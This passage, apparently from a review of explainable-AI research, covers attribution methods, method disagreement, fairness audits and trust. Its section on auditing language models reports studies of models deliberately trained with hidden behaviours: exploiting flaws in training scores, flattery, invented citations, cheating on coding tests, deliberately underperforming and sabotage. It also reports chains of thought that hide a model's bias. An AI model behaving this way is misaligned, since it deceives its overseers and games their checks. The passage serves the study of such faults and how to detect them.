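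When the X-ray contained the tag, the faulty model's attributions highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal heat map, with only the tag marked, was between 0.65 and 0.81. But a sound model's attributions for the same X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although that model was not using the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound model was faulty. On X-rays without the tag, there was nothing for a heat map to highlight, and the methods did not clearly reveal the fault. None of them reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

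The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw heat maps from an attribution method called SmoothGrad. Some saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user has defined. Others saw influential training examples, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers told half of the groups about possible spurious signals. These are the median recommendations, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

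| | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made unwarned people more cautious about the faulty model, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential examples gave the sound model the same rating. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible fault the user already suspects, but are ineffective for discovering one the user does not suspect.

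### Why it matters to know what to look for

Developers can better choose which cases to explain if they already suspect a fault. Idahl and colleagues built a training set of film reviews in which no negative review contained the word "movie", so the model learned to treat the word as praise. Its accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected. A developer who read ten randomly chosen explanations would have at most a 29% chance of seeing an affected review, and would need to read about 90 for a 95% chance. If the developer already suspected the word, they could find every case in seconds by searching for it.

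The developer also has to recognise the fault when it appears. For example, it looks harmless when "movie" is highlighted as a positive word in an enthusiastic review. In the lender's case, a reference number at the top of the list would look odd to anyone. But a model could rely just as wrongly on the length of the applicant's employment, and most people would find that natural.

A developer who already suspects a particular fault can also use a more decisive method. TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has named. Changing an input by hand also requires the developer to know what to test, but it needs no explanation method. Explanations therefore tend to be most reliable when the developer could also have run a direct test. Their main advantage ought to be in suggesting hypotheses, but the evidence that they help with this is weaker.

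### How data scientists use the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 professionals at a large technology company. They gave the participants a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and census data containing the kinds of problems data scientists often meet. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

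In one of the planted problems, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as happens when someone fills in missing values carelessly. The charts showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote that they were not sure why 38 had such a strong effect, "but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three different names. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

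A survey of 197 data scientists followed. About half saw charts relabeled so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as less ready for deployment. Of all respondents, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral. People using the GAM read the charts more accurately than those using SHAP and found the work less demanding.

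All participants had one of the tools, so the study cannot show whether they would have found more problems without it. It does show that people can see a fault displayed and still not act on it. A count of the ages in the data would also have revealed the surplus of 38-year-olds, and participants might have found it harder to explain away because it would not have looked like a finding about the model.

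Baghele's (2021) master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, took a similar approach at the Dutch bank ING. Unclear charts again led people to reason by intuition, but they also made some participants suspicious of the explanations, the data and the model. Over-trust is still a common reaction to confusing charts, and Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused or over-trusted explainability tools.

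### When the methods disagree

A careful developer might run two attribution methods and compare them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one said they had often seen the methods disagree, meaning that the methods gave different top inputs, a different order of inputs, or opposite signs for the same input.

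Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. If each method lists its top *k* inputs, the simplest measures are:

feature agreement = (inputs on both lists) / *k*

sign agreement = (inputs on both lists with the same sign) / *k*

With the average applicant as the reference, the lender's original formula gave attributions of −1 for income, −3 for missed payments and −1 for the address. With a row of zeros as the reference, it gave +5, −6 and +1. For *k* = 3, feature agreement is 3/3, because both lists contain all three inputs, but sign agreement is 1/3, because only the attribution for missed payments keeps its sign. Both sets of attributions are correct. Two methods can disagree because one is wrong or because they calculate different things, and the agreement measures cannot distinguish between these cases.

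The researchers compared six explanation methods on several models. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings), but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

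Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They picked the SHAP explanation in 66.7% of the disagreements that included one.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to reduce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would avoid some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Another response is to find out which method is most faithful to the model. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) plants a spurious correlation and uses faithfulness tests to predict which method will reveal it best. This is more useful to a developer,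 though a method that reveals a planted fault may still miss a different one.

Choosing SHAP as the standard would not end the disagreement either. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), SHAP and related tools have split into competing versions that make different assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent. Those assumptions affect the explanation in the same way as the choice between the average applicant and a row of zeros.

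### Searching language models for planted faults

Most of the studies so far used classifiers with a fixed list of answers. A language model can produce almost any text, so its faults are often patterns of behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations. A developer may not know which questions would reveal them. Since 2025, researchers have tested explanation methods on such models through auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

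In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others gave four human teams a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

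Software can use explanations to find faults. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent, a language model that plans and carries out its own search. It could talk to a faulty model with a hidden objective, search the training data and look at features inside the model. In one example, the features led it to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers found that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. However, they had used this model while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

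Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, or writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. None of the models would readily admit to its behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, tried to identify the behaviour. It could chat with the target in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool, with the same limit on text each time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and one correct guess was enough for success.

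| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that got the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that supplied the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
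| Chat, and a change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools sample the model's output in many different ways rather than looking inside the model, so they are closer to thorough error analysis than to explanation. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, largely because the agent used them too little or chose poor prompts.

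Tools that read or change the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest type of model, but for the harder types they left it roughly the same or lowered it by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but made a real difference in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the helper tools, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

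In another case, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and often missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues comment that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. The people who looked at X-rays without knowing about the tag had a very similar problem. A more capable agent might make better use of the same clue.

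### What planted faults can prove

Comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning gave much better results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each of 33 finetuned models and its original on ordinary web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and turned the average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only question the two models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

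The method needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which a developer often has but an outsider may not. More importantly, the researchers suspect that the traces are so clear because each model was trained on one narrow subject, and they warn that such models may not realistically represent models with broader training. The same concern applies to every experiment with planted faults, including AuditBench, because a fault that developed gradually over ordinary training might be much harder to read from the activations.

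Most of these games also do not measure false alarms, because every target has something wrong with it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is only a rough indication, because there were just five models, and the study tested the audit as a whole, so it does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

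According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), outside auditors can generally only send a model text and read its replies before its release. The AuditBench results suggest that they can still find a good deal this way. But Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which this kind of access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, so even auditors who prompt well sometimes need access to a model's internals.

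### Sparse autoencoders as a way to fix faults

A developer who finds a feature linked to a fault might try to correct the model by turning that feature down, which is called steering. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and others, compared steering methods and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this underrated autoencoders. On the same benchmark, they got results close to those of LoRA, a form of retraining that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, using examples of what they were looking for. So the features can work well for steering, and part of the earlier poor result came from picking the wrong ones. But a developer who already has labelled examples of a fault can also retrain the model on them, and the best autoencoder results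 came close to those of retraining without clearly beating them. Both studies tested how well autoencoders help change a model, not how well they help people discover a fault.

### When are explanations better than error analysis?

Whether explanations help depends mainly on whether the fault produces visible mistakes. If it does, error analysis should come first. Idahl and colleagues point out that ordinary performance figures are enough to detect damaged weights, for example, because the model's answers are wrong. Explanations may then help to trace the cause. Error analysis can show that a model does badly on some cases, but not which of 100,000 training records have the wrong labels. Idahl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Koh and Liang swapped 10% of the labels and used influence functions to help find the affected records.

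Explanations have a clearer advantage when a model is right for the wrong reasons and the developer has no data from elsewhere to test it on. The newsgroup experiment is the strongest evidence for this, because test accuracy was higher for the wrong classifier, yet people with no training in machine learning could tell that an author's name had nothing to do with religion. The advantage shrinks if the cause is hard to see, like the blur, rare, like the word "movie", or plausible enough that nobody questions it. If data from another hospital or branch is available, testing on it is usually safer, since it can expose a fault nobody has thought of and doesn't require anyone to read a heat map correctly.

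For language models, the 2026 results favour starting with a large and varied set of prompts, then examining the model's internals for further leads or when prompting finds nothing. AuditBench is a fairer comparison than most because every investigator had the same budget. None of the studies of human developers described here compared a group given explanations with a group given the same amount of time for ordinary error analysis, so nobody yet knows how many hours an explanation method saves developers.

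## Can an explanation show that a model is biased?

A developer who finds that a model relies on a loan reference number does not have to argue that this is a fault. With bias, two people can agree on exactly what a model does and still disagree about whether it is fair. An auditor therefore has three separate questions to ask:

1. Do outcomes differ between groups?
2. Does the model use a protected attribute, such as race or sex, or a proxy for one?
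3. Is the difference justified?

An auditor can find out whether outcomes differ between groups by comparing approval rates or error rates, which requires only the model's outputs and a record of each person's group. *Contextualizing User Perceptions about Biases for Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, Bi and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical system that is right 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time for Asian patients and only 70% for African patients, because it learned from too little data on African patients. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis would not reveal those rates.

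An auditor can fairly easily find out whether a model uses a protected attribute that is one of its inputs by changing the attribute, running the model again and seeing whether the output changes. Explanations become more useful when the model uses proxies for the attribute, because the auditor then has to know which inputs affect the output and how those inputs differ between groups. Whether a difference is justified depends on facts about the world and a moral or legal judgement, neither of which the model contains.

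### An input that stands in for a group

As the bias auditor's example showed, the lender's original formula gives lower scores to a group whose members move house more often, which can greatly affect approvals. For example, suppose two applicants each earn £30,000 and have missed two payments. One has lived at the same address for three years and scores 6 − 6 + 3 = 3, so the lender approves the loan. The other moved in a year ago and scores 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, so the lender refuses.

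Now suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, all with this income and payment record. People in group B move house more often:

| | Three years at address (approved) | One year at address (refused) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Group B | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Group membership is not an input, so it receives no attribution, and changing it in the lender's records would not change an applicant's score. An auditor who tested only for direct use of the protected attribute would find nothing wrong.

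Reading the explanations of individual refusals would not help much either. Compared with the average applicant, each refused applicant gets attributions of 0 for income, −3 for missed payments and −1 for the address. Missed payments are the largest factor in all 90 refusals, but they contribute nothing to the gap between the groups, because all 200 applicants missed the same number. The address, which each explanation lists as a minor factor, accounts for the whole gap.

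*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types, including claims that explanations let people report on fairness, find the sources of unfairness or reduce it. The survey found that some articles treated a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal outcomes. A low attribution does not guarantee this, because other inputs can carry the same information, and popular methods such as LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between inputs. A low attribution is also not necessary for equal outcomes. If two groups differ in their average credit scores, for instance, a lender may have to consider group membership to approve both at the same rate.

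Earlier research cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that commercial hiring tools can also disadvantage a group even when their makers exclude protected attributes from the inputs. The same research found that vendors often cannot support with evidence their claims to have reduced bias.

### Attributing the gap

An auditor can get a more useful explanation by attributing the gap between groups instead of one person's score. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe one way to do this. The auditor measures the gap, shuffles one input's values at random among all the applicants, runs the model again and measures the new gap. After repeating this several times, the auditor calculates:

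contribution of an input = original gap − average gap after shuffling that input

For the lender, the original gap in approval rates is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. Shuffling income or missed payments changes nothing because everyone has the same values, so both contribute 0. Shuffling years at the address gives each group an average approval rate of 55%. The gap then averages zero, apart from chance, so years at the address contribute about 50 points.

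This calculation identifies the proxy, which neither the approval rates nor the 90 individual explanations did. With only three inputs, the auditor could have found it almost as quickly by comparing the groups' averages for each input. But a network may have hundreds of inputs that differ between groups, and only some of them will affect its decisions. The method is less reliable when several inputs carry the same information. For example, people might renew their phone contracts when they move, so if the lender also used the length of each applicant's contract, shuffling the address alone would leave part of the gap in place and make the address look less important than it is.

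### Is the difference justified?

Suppose the lender replies that people who have moved recently are less likely to repay. This may be true in both groups, in which case the lender has at least a business reason for using the address. Or people in group B may move often because landlords offer them only short leases, but still repay as reliably as anyone else. The formula, the approval rates and the attributions are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs repayment records, and the lender has none for the people it refused.

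Even with perfect records, the auditor would have to choose a measure of fairness, and no explanation of the formula can show which one to use. Suppose the 80 people approved in group A and the 30 approved in group B are exactly those who would have repaid. The lender has then approved every qualified person, so it satisfies equality of opportunity, which Daish and colleagues define as approving the same share of the qualified people in each group. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates overall. The ratio of the approval rates is 30/80, or 0.375. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that under US anti-discrimination law a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

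A large attribution for a protected attribute is a good reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the model is unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that condemning every model that uses a protected attribute directly rests on an assumption people seldom state, that differences between groups come from personal choices and not from injustice. They give the example of a standardised test used to predict success at college. Some people can afford coaching and retakes, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership as an input can adjust for this.

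Explanations can reveal a kind of unfairness that approval rates miss. Two groups might have the same refusal rate even though most refused applicants in one group score 2 and most in the other score −4. Counterfactuals would show that refused applicants in the second group generally need much larger changes to get a loan. Deck and colleagues count this as a separate kind of disparity, and add that explanations may be less accurate for one group than for another.

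The owner of a biased model can design its explanations to conceal the bias, so an auditor should not rely on explanations the owner supplies. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify that a model is fair if the auditor can see only its inputs and outputs.

### How explanations affect judgements of fairness

Much of the research on explanations and fairness has asked people how fair a model seems. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The data came from Broward County, Florida, and had a known racial bias. Some participants saw a model trained on the original data, and others saw one trained on data adjusted to reduce the bias. The adjustment changed the model's weight for race from 0.177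 to −0.036.

Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. The two global styles were a list of how much weight the model gave to each input and a summary of how often people in each category, such as each age band, had reoffended. The two local styles were a counterfactual and a report on what had happened to similar defendants. Every participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of these, the researchers had picked defendants for whom the model trained on the original data would have changed its prediction if their race had been different.

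Participants rated those predictions as less fair than the others, and the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. The local explanations showed the difference between individual cases better than the global ones. The counterfactuals showed it most clearly, since they could state that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But this lowered fairness ratings only among people who already objected to using race. About a third of the participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one.

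The explanations showed both sets of people that race affected the prediction. How people judged this depended on their existing views about whether it should, so they disagreed about whether the effect was justified, which the explanations did not address. The study also made the problem easier to see than it would normally be. Changing the defendant's race changed the prediction in only 23 cases and left it unchanged in 992, but cases where it changed made up a third of those each participant saw.

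*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) shows how far a model's apparent fairness can differ from the fairness of its outcomes. In the study, 600 people read short online biographies and decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations, eight of them correct. The six wrong recommendations all followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

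A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw LIME explanations of a model that used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw LIME explanations of a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. The researchers had chosen biographies on which the two models agreed, so the recommendations were equally biased whichever explanation participants saw. Participants still rated the first model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average and the second's at 2.54.

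People were judging the words the model used, which the explanations described accurately. But anyone who took the higher rating as evidence of fairer outcomes would have been wrong, since the outcomes were the same. The lender's auditor would make the same mistake by approving the formula because it contains only income, missed payments and years at an address.

### Do people correct biased advice?

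In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, participants overruled the model more often when they thought it was unfair. Those who gave it the lowest fairness rating rejected 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest rejected 31%. But the people who rejected more recommendations rejected more correct ones as well as more wrong ones, so explanations that help people notice bias may not help them correct it.

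| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants' decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Difference between the shares of women and men professors labelled as teachers | 19.3 points | Larger than without an explanation | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Explanations that highlighted gendered words halved this gap, partly because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and partly because they made more about men. This is an improvement if the only aim is to spread errors more evenly, but more men could miss job advertisements because they were wrongly labelled as teachers. Maria De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, says in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override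 AI?* that the explanations do not lead people to make "better quality decisions or fairer decisions".

The job-related explanations had a worse effect. They gave participants no obvious reason to suspect bias, so participants accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations about men, and the differences between men and women grew.

Goyal and colleagues tested proxies directly. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, and the model had learned to score applicants from women's colleges lower. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

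More people noticed that the model was unfair when the chart included gender. Including the university instead made no significant difference to how many noticed. In both cases, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who did not. One participant, whose chart showed a women's college counting against the applicant, wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". The chart was supposed to help this participant question the model, but it seems to have given them a reason to agree with it.

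After ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were attended mostly by women. Approvals of women then rose among participants who had charts of the university's influence. But participants with both the charts and the information about universities did not make significantly fairer decisions than those with neither, so the information mainly undid the harm from the charts. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to use the chart to tell whether a prediction was discriminatory. Another reasoned that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

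That last comment is more reasonable than it sounds, because the researchers had added gender to real loan records in a way that made the women in their data repay on time less often than the men. Participants therefore scored higher on accuracy when they agreed with the biased model and lower when they approved more women. The experiment can show whether participants moved towards equal approval rates, but it can't show whether they should have done so.

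The two studies seem to conflict on what happens when an explanation reveals gender. Schoeffer and colleagues found that it led participants to reject stereotyped advice, while Goyal and colleagues found that it led participants to approve fewer women. The difference may come from what else the explanations showed. In the biographies, nearly everything highlighted was connected with gender, whereas the loan charts also showed the loan size, the applicant's job and other ordinary inputs. Participants who saw the charts could discount gender and still find reasons to agree with the model. At least one did, writing that the other negative factors still pointed to late payment. An earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite also found that explanations of a biased model led people to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped seeing its advice.

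### Testing group-level explanations

Daish and colleagues showed participants which inputs caused the gap between groups, which neither of those studies did, and their results were more encouraging. They recruited 48 people in the US, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal records did not differ by race or sex. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the model's overall racial bias and each input's contribution to it. The researchers did not use a real model. They set the recommendations to be right half of the time and produced the charts with a random-number generator.

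For each participant, the researchers measured the absolute difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates. The average difference fell from 26.6 to 11.1 points when participants had the charts. Other measures of racial bias and sex bias also fell, while accuracy stayed at about 60%.

However, participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and these different numbers could account for the whole improvement. With only four Black and four white candidates, one more correct decision in one group than in the other produces a 25-point difference in accuracy. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each difference, the differences do not cancel out across participants. The last row of the table gives the average difference expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time for both groups, if each decision is independent.

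| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average difference in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average difference expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The table suggests that the different numbers of decisions mattered, at least for this measure, although the researchers had concluded from a simulation before the study that they would not. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Still, a study that gave everyone the same number of decisions in each condition, with charts calculated from a real model, would be much better evidence that group-level explanations make people fairer.

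### What language models leave out of their reasons

A language model that screens job applications can give its reasons in ordinary prose. To judge whether those reasons reveal bias, researchers need an independent measure of the bias, and most use a method from older research on human employers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which two economists sent employers identical résumés under different names to test whether the applicant's apparent race mattered. Researchers can easily run the same test on a model. Because the résumés are otherwise identical, a consistent gap in outcomes shows that the name caused the difference, and researchers do not need the model's explanation to establish this. The paper also notes that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

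The test still has to resemble the way employers use the model. In earlier studies, a simple instruction not to discriminate had removed most of the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept such an instruction in every prompt but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, which had all seemed nearly unbiased, now had gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Where there was a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

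In some of the tests, the models wrote a short chain of thought before answering yes or no. Karvonen and Marks found that this reasoning did not reveal the bias, because the models justified their decisions in neutral terms. A model might write that a candidate lacks experience in a certain area, and this could be true. An auditor would have to see what the model decided for the same résumé under another name to find out that the missing experience did not determine the decision.

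Removing names did not solve the problem. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly white students. The models' decisions differed by college, and again their reasoning gave no sign that race played a part. The college was a proxy, like the lender's address, but these models had not been trained on the employer's past hiring decisions.

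According to *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a 2023 paper by Turpin and others showed that a chain of thought can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its true cause. The hiring studies apply this finding to decisions that employers now delegate to models.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for biases that affect a model's decisions but the model does not mention in its reasoning. On the résumés that Karvonen and Marks used, it found gender bias in five of seven models, always in favour of women. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, a bias nobody had been looking for. The effects were between 3% and 5%, compared with 6% to 12% in the earlier study, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning before answering reduces bias. Asking a model to reason may therefore reduce its bias somewhat but reveal little about the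 bias that remains.

Models sometimes mention an attribute that affects their decisions, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* records these cases separately. An auditor has good reason to investigate if a model writes that it prefers a candidate because she is a woman, but learns very little if the model's explanation doesn't mention gender.

### Looking for bias inside a language model

A model's activations can provide evidence of bias that is missing from its stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks collected a model's activations on a separate set of artificial examples, averaged them for each racial group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the model's activations associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way. Then, while the model was reading real résumés, they set its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.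 For example, if the averages along the race direction were 1 for one group and 3 for the other, every résumé would be given a value of 2, whatever name or college it contained.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for a third. In tests without bias, the average share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

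The edit also helps to explain the college results. Removing the information along the race direction substantially reduced the gap in interview rates, even though the researchers had found that direction using examples unrelated to these colleges. They regard this as their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race. Comparing interview rates alone cannot rule out that a model prefers a college for its prestige or location. The edit is not conclusive either, because a direction associated with race may also carry other information, but it is better evidence about whether the models used a proxy than anything they wrote.

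Other researchers have looked for the judgements that connect a candidate's group with the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations associated with expertise, and finds that moving the activations either way along it changes how many candidates the model would hire. The study also finds that behavioural tests often underestimate the differences between groups inside the model. A difference in the activations harms nobody unless it affects a decision, so auditors should be careful with this second finding. Such a difference may still be a useful warning, because it could affect decisions in another setting. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested seemed fair until the prompts became realistic.

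An auditor can also describe a language model's decisions from outside, in a form similar to the lender's formula. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) uses artificial candidates with measured qualifications and stated demographic attributes, and estimates how much weight each model gives to each qualification and attribute. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the later training that developers use to make a model behave as they want, had shifted the model's internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, and those of race and gender in the opposite direction. An audit that covered only race and gender could have missed the disadvantage to disabled candidates.

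These estimates show which attributes count and by how much, and when two candidates have identical qualifications, treating them differently is hard to justify. College is less clear, since an employer might have a legitimate interest in what a candidate studied and where. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations to find out whether race causes the preference, but it can submit the same résumé with different names and colleges, using its own job descriptions and instructions, and count how many of each the model selects.

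## Do explanations lead people to trust AI systems when they should?

In several of the bias experiments, explanations changed how often people followed a model's advice without making them better at recognizing bad advice. This can also happen when bias is not an issue. A loan officer who reads an explanation may come to trust the lender's model more, but that is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

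### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Research on this subject uses three easily confused ideas: trustworthiness, trust and reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as being right in 95% of cases. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) separates the two and points out that people can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one. Reliance is what people do, such as accepting a recommendation. An officer who distrusts the model may still accept everything it recommends because overruling it means extra paperwork. A questionnaire about trust would give a misleading picture of that officer's decisions.

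Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people trust a system to do something specific, which the paper calls a contract. A loan officer might trust the lender's model to predict repayment accurately but not to treat two groups equally. Trust also requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a system does not measure trust if they have nothing to lose from a wrong answer.

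On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher can test this by making the system better or worse and measuring whether trust changes. Suppose the lender swapped its model for one that makes twice as many mistakes, but kept the same screens and charts. If the officers trusted the new model just as much after months of using it, their trust must have come from something else, such as the professional-looking screens. It would have been unwarranted even while the old model was working well. (The data scientists who trusted their explanation tools because the tools were public and popular had much the same problem.)

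Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. People can find that a system's reasoning matches their idea of good reasoning, or they can look at its results, for instance in tests on realistic cases. Explanations mostly help people judge the reasoning. But someone who has no idea what good reasoning about a task looks like cannot develop warranted trust this way, however simple the explanation is.

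As the interviews with practitioners suggested, "building trust" is an ambiguous aim. A vendor may simply want people to trust its product more, because people buy and use products they trust, whereas a careful user wants to trust the system when it is reliable and distrust it when it isn't.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) uses "trust enforcement" to mean presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment" to mean giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. It also quotes the aim of DARPA's explainable AI programme, which was to help users "appropriately trust" AI systems. According to Jacovi and colleagues, papers in the field commonly leave out that qualification and give the aim as increasing users' trust.

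### How accuracy can rise while judgement gets worse

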